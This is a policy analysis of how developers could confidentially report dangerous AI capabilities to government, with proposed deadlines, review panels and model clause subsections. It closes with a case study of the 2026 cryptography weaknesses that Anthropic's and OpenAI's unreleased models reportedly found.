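Most federal proposals from 2026 deal with incidents. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) would require reports of critical safety incidents "involving deployed models", which leaves out findings about unreleased ones. It would fill part of that gap by having CAISI, the federal testing institute, evaluate the most capable models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a company could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Khan (2026), in a commentary with the same title, points out that OpenAI's incident rule still needs a defined trigger, a reporting deadline, a named recipient and confidentiality rules.

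Under Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), developers would report incidents to one agency within 15 days. The reports would go to other federal agencies and national laboratories but stay exempt from public-records law. The theft of a model's weights would count as an incident even if nobody was hurt. Developers would disclose dangerous capabilities mainly in public risk reports, which they might publish only every six months.

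The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* describes a bipartisan draft with the same 15-day limit, or 24 hours if someone's life is at imminent risk. State attorneys general, who can sue the developer, could choose to receive the reports too. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft's definition of an incident doesn't require actual harm. Outside auditors might have to file an extra report if a model's unexpected capabilities cast doubt on their earlier conclusions, so a capability alone could trigger that report, but only if an auditor noticed it.

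A House bill introduced on 25 June would require developers to report dangerous capabilities themselves, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that were more ambitious and had been proposed by 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. If one of them passes, confidential reports should still go to a body separate from that regulator.

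The executive branch already offers a limited promise of secrecy. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, set up a voluntary scheme for models with advanced cyber capabilities. Developers can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to other trusted partners, under confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements. But the order creates no right enforceable in court against the government.

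### Eight steps and their time limits

None of these proposals sets a deadline for every stage between a test result and a warning. The limits below are judgements, not research findings.

| Step | Main choice | Time limit | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record the finding | Testers write it down, or software logs every test | 24 hours after the result | Entries cluster just before product launches |
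| Decide internally | One named officer, or a committee | 72 hours after the record | Findings become milder without new tests |
| Send the report | Full details, or a short notice first | 24 hours after the decision | Staff discuss findings by ordinary email |
| Acknowledge it | Automatic receipt, or a call from a case officer | 24 hours, or one hour if the model is public | Developers phone other officials instead |
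| Assess it independently | Read the developer's logs, or rerun the test | 7 days for a first view, 30 for a full one | Assessments repeat the developer's wording |
| Decide on onward disclosure | No warning, a narrow one or a wide one | 7 days after the assessment, or 24 hours in an emergency | The answer is always the same |
| Warn those who can act | Everyone at once, or in stages | 48 hours after the decision | Recipients don't know what to do |
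| Review the secrecy | It continues until someone ends it, or ends unless someone renews it | 90 days after the report, then every six months | Every renewal gives the same reasons |

The first three limits add up to five days, a third of the time the federal proposals allow for incidents. An incident may take a week to investigate, but a first notice of a capability can be one page, with details to follow. Five days is feasible, since OpenAI told the public about Astra the day after it reached its first conclusion.

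Software should log the tests automatically. Litigants can demand test records, so a cautious lawyer might advise testers to write down as little as possible.

One officer should decide internally whether to send the report, since committee members can blame each other for a delay. Anthropic already proposes that each developer name the officer accountable for its safety framework, and that officer could also make this decision. If the officer hasn't decided after 72 hours, the report should go out anyway. O'Brien and colleagues note that companies and the evaluators they hire have no clear way to settle disagreements about how serious a finding is, so the simplest answer is to send both opinions.

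The first notice should describe what the model can do but not how. O'Brien and colleagues advise the coordinator to collect only what it needs to sort reports. Government experts can study the method on an isolated computer at the developer's offices, so there is no second copy to steal. The developer then controls what the experts see, so the experts also need the right to rerun the test.

The 30-day assessment period matches the access period in the executive order. Khan argues that because there are only about five frontier developers, the government might be able to do such assessments itself sooner than a new industry of private assessors could. She also objects to OpenAI's rule on missed deadlines because it would let models through when evaluators were overloaded, and suggests a limited extension instead. An overdue assessment of a confidential report should go to the official who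 can halt a model under subsection 6 of the model clause. That official would decide using the available evidence.

Warnings should usually go out in stages, first to the people who can fix the problem, then to those who run the systems at risk, and last to the public.

Secrecy should end unless the receiving body renews it, and the body should have to give new reasons each time, because easy renewal can make secrecy permanent. Under American patent law, an order to keep an invention secret lasts at most a year, but agencies can renew it indefinitely, and more than 5,000 such orders are in force. The receiving body should also decide separately whether to keep a finding's existence secret and whether to keep the method secret, because the method may stay dangerous for decades after everyone knows the capability exists.

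### Reviewing a disputed decision in private

A developer may think a warning would help attackers, or an inspector may think the receiving body is wrong to stay silent. Neither can argue this in open court without revealing the secret, but the Uniform Mediation Act's closed hearing offers a model for handling such disputes.

For AI, a panel of a retired judge and two technical experts could hold the hearing. All three would have security clearance and no ties to the receiving body or the developers. The people at risk can't attend because they don't know about the danger, so a lawyer with clearance should argue for them. Since 2015, the secret court that approves American intelligence surveillance has similarly been able to appoint outside lawyers to argue for privacy.

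The panel would read the report, the independent assessment, the receiving body's written reasons and the exact text of the proposed warning. Someone who runs the kind of system at risk would also need to give evidence about what a warning would let them do. The panel would then ask whether a narrower warning would work as well, and whether the warning would clearly prevent more harm than it caused. These questions would replace the mediation test's questions about availability and need.

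The panel should rule on an objection to a warning within 72 hours, and the warning should wait for the ruling. If lives are in immediate danger, the warning should go out first and the hearing should follow. The panel can take 14 days to rule on a complaint that the receiving body has wrongly stayed silent, since the panel may need new evidence. Anthropic suggests a similar sequence for restrictions on models, with emergency measures that lapse if a court doesn't uphold them.

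The main weakness is that three people meeting in private may come to trust the officials they see every month too much. Fixed terms would help a little, and so would letting the developer appeal to a court.

### When the government wants to use the capability

A mediator gains nothing from the builder's confession, but a government that learns of a model able to break into well-defended computers may want that ability for its own spies. A warning would help the spies' targets protect themselves, along with everyone else.

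The United States already faces this conflict over software flaws. When an agency discovers a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about, it can tell the maker, so the maker can fix it, or keep quiet and use the flaw to break into other people's computers. The government decides which through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Under a charter the White House published in 2017, the agency submits the flaw to a group of departments that includes Commerce, Homeland Security, Defense and the CIA. They have five business days to declare an interest. If they can't agree, a board of their representatives weighs the flaw's value for intelligence and law enforcement against the risk to people who use the software. Each year, the board reviews any flaw it has kept secret.

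Critics have three main complaints. The first is that the National Security Agency (NSA), which exploits such flaws, runs the secretariat. Ari Schwartz and Rob Knake, two former White House cybersecurity officials, proposed in 2016 that Homeland Security take over that role. The second is that the charter exempts flaws that come with a non-disclosure agreement, so an agency can buy a flaw on terms that keep it out of the process. The third is that a president can change the process without asking Congress, because it rests on White House policy.

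The danger of keeping a flaw secret became clear in 2017. The NSA had reportedly used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years before someone stole its tool for exploiting it. The agency then alerted Microsoft, which issued a fix in March. Many users had still not installed the fix by May, when the WannaCry attack used the flaw to hit more than 200,000 computers, including some in British hospitals.

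Supporters of secrecy reply that undisclosed flaws give the government valuable intelligence and that outsiders seldom find the same ones. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation estimated in 2017 that outsiders discover about 5.7% of secretly held flaws within a year. This defence is weaker for AI because a rival that trains a similar model gets the whole ability at once, perhaps within months.

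Using a reported capability could also discourage the next report. If a developer reports a finding and an intelligence agency then demands the model, the developer may describe its next finding more vaguely. O'Brien and colleagues also see an international downside, and suggest that the United States credibly signal to other countries that it doesn't intend to use a capability against them.

An agency that wants to use a capability should therefore have no vote on the warning. It could ask the review panel in writing for one delay of up to 30 days, but would have to show that the delay would not leave the public in serious danger. These rules would not stop an agency from developing the same capability itself. The 2026 executive order also lets the NSA's director decide which models the order covers. The next section examines the NSA's part in the cryptography findings.

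### Reports to several countries

The same chemical-plant controller may be in use in Texas and Rotterdam, so more than one country may need the warning. O'Brien and colleagues suggest sharing reports with close intelligence partners, with single countries or through existing arms-control groups, and OpenAI wants democracies to set up "trusted channels" for such information. Neither proposal settles whose secrecy rules would apply.

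Each extra recipient adds risk. In the earlier example, the risk from telling a few vetted officials was valued at $1 million. If each foreign government adds the same risk, telling five adds $5 million. A warning could easily prevent more than $1 million of harm in a country with dozens of the plants, but a country with none doesn't need to know.

A report that is legally protected in one country isn't automatically protected in another. An American privilege doesn't bind a French court, and European authorities may share what they receive. The safest arrangement is for one country's receiving body to hold the full report and send its counterparts abroad a short notice that omits the method, on condition that they ask before passing it on. The developer must still be free to meet its reporting duties abroad. Otherwise a government that wanted to exploit a capability could use its own secrecy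 law to keep its allies from learning about it.

### Totals that outsiders can check

Outsiders can't judge decisions they never see, but they can check whether the system is working. Each year the receiving body should publish:

- how many reports it received, and how many led to a warning;
- how long each step took, and how often someone missed a deadline;
- how many delays agencies requested, and how many the panel allowed;
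- how many findings are still secret, and for how long.

The Vulnerabilities Equities Process shows why the totals must include the cases that stay secret. An official count for the 2023 fiscal year reported 39 disclosed flaws but not the number kept secret. Without that number, readers cannot tell whether the government disclosed 39 flaws out of 40, which would be reassuring, or 39 out of 400.

With so few developers, even a total can reveal which company a report came from. If the year's only biology report arrived just after a company delayed a product, readers would guess that the report was about that company. The receiving body can avoid this by combining subject categories in the totals and publishing them a year late. An inspector should also check the totals against a random sample of the files, because officials could otherwise make up the numbers.

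The receiving body could also publish a digital fingerprint of its whole log every quarter. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file, and any change to the file changes the code. Nobody could later add, delete or backdate an entry unnoticed, and the code wouldn't reveal the log's contents. The fingerprint couldn't expose a report that officials had never logged, so developers should keep their receipts.

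Four more subsections would add these rules to the model clause:

11. *A developer must notify the receiving body within five days of a test result that subsection 9 covers. The receiving body must acknowledge the notice within a day, assess the finding within 30 days and decide on a warning within seven more. If it misses a deadline, the case goes to the official named under subsection 6.*
12. *A developer or an inspector may ask an independent panel to review a decision about a warning in a closed hearing. The panel must rule within 72 hours if the receiving body has decided to warn, and within 14 days if it has not.*
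13. *An agency that wants to use a reported capability has no vote on a warning. The panel may grant it one delay of up to 30 days.*
14. *Secrecy about the existence of a finding ends after 90 days unless the receiving body renews it, with new reasons, for up to six months at a time. The receiving body must publish yearly totals that include the findings still secret.*

### A timeline for an invented finding

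This example returns to the chemical-plant controllers, in the version where the plants can't disconnect them and can only watch for signs of an attack.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | A tester sees the model take over a replica of the controller. Software logs the result. |
| 2 | The named officer can't rule out a listed capability and decides to report it. A colleague disagrees, and the officer attaches her objection. The developer restricts the model to 12 staff. |
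| 3 | The developer sends a one-page notice without the method. |
| 4 | A case officer acknowledges it and arranges a visit. |
| 10 | Government testers repeat the result at the developer's offices. |
| 24 | The full assessment concludes that a narrow warning would help the plants much more than it would help attackers. |
| 27 | The receiving body decides to warn the heads of security at the largest plants. |
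| 28 | The developer objects that the draft mentions AI. An intelligence agency asks for a 30-day delay so that it can use the capability abroad. |
| 30 | After a closed hearing, the panel removes the reference to AI and refuses the delay. |
| 31 | The warning goes out. Two allied countries with similar plants receive the same text. |
| 93 | The manufacturer needs five more months to build a safer controller, so the receiving body renews the secrecy. |
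| 275 | The largest plants have installed the new controller. The receiving body announces that the finding existed but keeps the method secret. |
| The following year | The published totals include one more report, one more warning and one more refused delay. |

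## The 2026 cryptography findings as a test of the design

Anthropic and OpenAI privately told the government about cryptographic weaknesses that their unreleased models had found, which is roughly what a developer would do under the proposed scheme. The government later warned the public without revealing the method. No law like the model clause was in force, so the episode helps to show where one would have made a difference.

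### What the companies and agencies state

Most encryption on the internet depends on mathematical problems that computers cannot solve in a reasonable time. If the mathematics behind an algorithm turns out to be weak, everyone who uses the algorithm has to replace it, because a patch cannot fix it. Anthropic and OpenAI write in their joint statement of 5 December that the weaknesses they found are of this kind and "have always existed". Post-quantum cryptography, a newer set of algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers, rests on different mathematics and does not share these weaknesses. The companies see no immediate threat to the public. They have restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks.

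Three days earlier, on 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects classified American systems, had told the operators of those systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. In a separate statement that day, the NSA and two other federal cybersecurity offices said that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The three offices judged that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Eight technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the call for faster migration. Sabin (2026) points out in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* that the NSA did not identify the AI companies or the algorithms.

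The NSA briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The centre's chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid but posed no immediate threat, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*.

### What unnamed sources add

The official account leaves out how the government treated the companies after they reported. VandeHei's Axios article of 6 December, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026), describes months of private talks but names no sources for them. A Reuters report of the same day, carried by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), relies on two unnamed people familiar with the matter.

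| Claim | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses and reported them privately | Both companies; the agencies confirm that AI companies disclosed discoveries |
| Talks with the NSA and CAISI, the federal AI testing institute, began in the summer and also involved Google | VandeHei |
| The companies have not broken encryption but plausibly could with enough computing power | VandeHei |
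| The government asked the companies to pause this research | VandeHei and both of Reuters' sources |
| Anthropic's research has been on hold since October | One of Reuters' sources |
| Google's research came almost to a standstill in November | Both of Reuters' sources |
| The NSA is considering security clearances for researchers and a first look at significant findings | Both of Reuters' sources |
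| The administration has rejected or pulled back several AI models | VandeHei |

The two accounts differ on whether all three companies paused. Reuters' sources say that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all did, while VandeHei writes that this is unclear. The companies' joint statement mentions no pause. OpenAI referred Reuters to that statement, and the NSA, Anthropic and Google did not respond. The New York Times had already reported that OpenAI and Anthropic paused at the NSA's request, so the pauses are fairly likely to have happened.

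The proposed restrictions are much less certain. Reuters could not find out whether the NSA intends them as formal requirements, how widely they would apply or which agency would enforce them.

### Secrecy without a known legal promise

Neither the companies nor the agencies have named a law that protects the reports. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is the most likely candidate, since a mathematical weakness is arguably a "cyber threat indicator". But the Act generally protects companies from lawsuits over sharing information with the government only if they send it through the Department of Homeland Security. If the companies went straight to the NSA and CAISI, as VandeHei's account suggests, they may not have had that protection. The state AI laws would not have required an incident report, because no incident had occurred.

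The missing privilege probably mattered little here. A bank whose encryption fails can't easily blame the company that discovered the weakness, because the weakness already existed. Anthropic's legal risk would come from theft. If criminals stole the method from Anthropic and used it to rob the bank, the bank could sue Anthropic for careless security and ask for Anthropic's report to the government. Under the model clause, the bank would get Anthropic's security records but not the report.

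According to VandeHei, the secret held for months even though people at several companies and agencies knew it. This is modest evidence that a small group can protect a dangerous method without a new statute.

The secrecy also restricted people outside the companies. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, writes in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026) that, as he understands it, the experts who know the details are sworn to secrecy and could lose access to further information if they speak. He does not claim to know the details himself. Secrecy in mediation chiefly protects the person who made the admission, whereas here it chiefly protected everyone who still uses the old algorithms. That is a good reason to keep the method secret but a weaker reason to stop experts from explaining what the public should do.

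### Who decided when to warn

The companies say they consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when, and urged it to move "responsibly and quickly". VandeHei reports that the NSA then issued its warning sooner than the companies had expected, so the government seems to have had the final say.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" on a podcast broadcast on 6 December and said the government was right to decide "who sees what when", Reuters reports. He described encryption as something of a special case because the government has such a strong interest in it. His support carries some weight because a pause hurts his own company. But OpenAI also needs the government's goodwill, and he was endorsing the government's role in general, not necessarily each of the NSA's proposals.

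Soghoian raises the possibility that the NSA already knew about these weaknesses. If it did, the companies' reports threatened a source of intelligence that it might have been using. There is no public evidence that the NSA knew, and only people with access to classified information can say whether it did. If VandeHei is right that the warning came early, that counts somewhat against the suspicion that the NSA stalled.

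Outsiders can't check the timing either, because the companies are withholding their discovery dates. The time limits proposed in the previous section allow 39 days from a developer's notice to a warning. If the companies reported the weaknesses as late as 30 September, the public waited 63 days. But they may have described only general progress in the summer and reported the actual weaknesses in November, in which case the government easily met the limit.

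Under the model clause, an inspector would know the dates and could challenge a delay. If the NSA wanted to use the weaknesses itself, it would have no vote on the warning.

Some organisations heard more than the public did, which fits the design, where staged warnings are preferred. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, posted that "we were briefed on something" but could not give all the details, as quoted in Tsai (2026), *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*. The date of Cloudflare's briefing is not public, nor are the names of the companies that received none.

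### Whether people at risk could act

The warning could be useful without revealing the method, because replacements for the weak algorithms already existed. The U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has been publishing post-quantum standards since 2024, and a company can adopt them without knowing what is wrong with its old encryption.

Replacing the affected cryptography everywhere will take years, however. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), a June 2026 executive order sets deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems and gives federal agencies until 2035 to finish. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their own systems by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had previously planned. They know more about the weaknesses than almost anyone, so other companies may learn more from their haste than from the official wording, although the two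 also have more money and engineers than most companies.

Some equipment will be harder to fix. Sabin notes that certain devices keep the same built-in protection for as long as they are in use, so their owners may have to buy new hardware.

Migration also can't protect information that has already leaked. The NSA warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now in the hope of reading it later. If a spy copied a company's encrypted messages in October, changing the encryption in December won't protect those messages. A delayed warning therefore does harm even when no attack is imminent.

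Withholding the algorithms' names also made it harder for organisations to decide what to replace first. Suppose a hospital uses one algorithm to protect patient records and another to check software updates for its scanners, and can replace only one this year. If officials told it which algorithm was weak, it could start there. But thousands of organisations would need the same information, and a leak would show attackers where to look. The receiving body could have confidentially advised the operators of the most important systems on what to replace first, while giving everyone else a general warning. It is not known whether the NSA did something like this.

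### Warnings that seemed to conflict

On 2 December the NSA told operators to "immediately accelerate" their migration and also signed a statement that there was no immediate and widespread threat. The two messages are compatible, just as a town may need to start rebuilding a dam this month even though the dam is unlikely to fail this year. But the agencies did not explain this, and few readers had seen such a message before. Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* quotes a cryptographer who called an NSA warning of this kind "quite rare".

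Well-informed people then gave the public different impressions. Prince told his followers not to underestimate the danger. According to Soghoian, former NSA official Rob Joyce said that people were reading too much into the advisories and that migration was a strategic priority, not an emergency. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply in value.

Unrelated research that Anthropic had published on 30 November added to the confusion. It concerned lattices, the mathematics behind some of the post-quantum standards, and outside cryptographers found it interesting but no threat to systems in use. When the NSA issued its warning on 2 December, Matishak and Martin could not tell whether it referred to this research. NIST's statement the next day did not settle the question. NIST said it had assessed the research Anthropic reported and remained confident in its post-quantum standards,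 but Soghoian notes that this seems to address the published work and not the private findings.

The companies explained on 5 December that the weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers. This gave attackers very little help, and the agencies could have said it on 2 December.

Soghoian worries that panic will push organisations into a rushed migration, which costs more and can knock important systems offline. He wants NIST, not the NSA, to speak for the government. That would help people who distrust the NSA, but NIST's statement was among the least informative. Whichever agency speaks should state in its first warning what people need to do, how soon, and which recent news the warning does not concern. The model clause requires a warning but does not specify its wording, and a confidentiality rule can't ensure that officials write clearly.

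### What happened to the companies that reported

If the unnamed sources are right, the companies' candour led the government to ask them to stop the research. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. On those figures, the pause used up about two-thirds of the lead, although the lead in cryptography may differ from the lead in general ability.

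The government has not published its reasons for the pauses or the proposed rules. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials fear China could steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption. This is a serious concern. *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic and OpenAI remain vulnerable to state hackers. If the companies make fewer discoveries, there is less to steal. VandeHei also argues that no other federal agency has the expertise and staff to test the top models and handle an encryption crisis. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, calls cooperation with the companies "essential to America's commercial leadership and our national security".

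The critics mostly object to restricting research, not to confidential reporting. Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would freely do the work that Americans could not, because "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) that stress-testing makes cryptography stronger. Anthropic and OpenAI, which have an obvious interest in the conclusion, cite her view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Castro (2026), in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, adds that limits on finding weaknesses could leave consumers, businesses and the government more exposed.

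A few months' delay could be valuable if defenders used it to replace the most exposed systems, even though the critics are right that a pause can't keep a mathematical weakness secret forever. The case for a pause therefore depends on how quickly defenders migrate, and most will need years. A short pause while the companies improve their security is easier to justify than an open-ended one.

In the 1990s the American government tried and failed to control the use and export of strong encryption programs, which is a warning for attempts to control AI. Only a few companies can build the most advanced AI models, so controls might work better this time, at least until foreign developers catch up.

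### Would clearances and a first look deter reports?

Giving the government a first look at findings could be nearly harmless. The companies already gave it private notice, and a duty to do so would resemble the reporting threshold in the model clause. But a first look would deter reporting if the agency that received it could also classify the finding, stop the research or use the weakness for spying. The first look should therefore go to a separate receiving body, which could bring in NSA experts when it needed them.

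Security clearances would do more damage because American AI companies employ many foreign researchers. Reuters reports that the companies would have to seek exemptions or limit important work to Americans. One of its sources said that some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own research.

In the invented example from the section on secrecy, a thorough test cost $2 million and, with good legal protection, left the developer $1.8 million better off on average. Suppose clearance rules add $2 million to the cost, because the developer has to replace foreign experts and wait for approvals. The developer now loses $200,000 on average and doesn't run the test. A use limit can't solve this problem, because it reduces what the developer may lose after reporting a bad finding, but the developer pays for clearances whether or not it finds anything.

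A pause could interfere with safety testing too. Anthropic and OpenAI say they test their models' cryptographic abilities before release. It isn't clear from the public accounts whether those tests have continued. If the tests stopped, a company might release a model without knowing that it could break a widely used algorithm. Safeguards might prevent customers from using such an ability, but they are hard to check if nobody has measured the ability.

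More findings are likely. Prince told Fortune that the week's scare was only the start (Nolan, 2026). How the government treats the first companies to report will influence what the next ones do.

### What the model clause would and would not have changed

The clause would have given the companies a clear promise about how officials could use their reports. It would also have given the decision on a warning to a body with no interest in exploiting the weaknesses, and required that body to record its reasons for any delay.

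It would not have protected them from the pause. Subsection 5 covers penalties and emergency orders against a model, whereas the NSA reportedly just asked the companies to stop some research. Officials who can get what they want by asking have little reason to issue an order that a judge could examine. The clause needs another subsection:

15. *If an agency asks a developer to stop or limit research because of a confidential report, it must give its reasons in writing. The request lapses after 30 days unless the independent panel renews it after a closed hearing. It may not cover tests that the developer needs in order to meet subsection 9.*

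A developer that wants government contracts might still give in to informal government pressure, and no statute can fully prevent that. No version of the clause would make hospitals migrate faster, keep foreign laboratories from finding the same weaknesses, or make a company's computers harder to break into.

The episode is also a poor guide to how often developers report, because nobody would know about a developer that found something similar and kept it secret. At least two companies came forward without any known legal promise, so a privilege isn't always necessary. But in the comparison with child-abuse reporting, they were closer to the teacher than to the patient, because they were reporting weaknesses in mathematics that other people had relied on for years. That is less embarrassing than reporting that their own product is unsafe, and the discovery also advertised how capable their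 models were.
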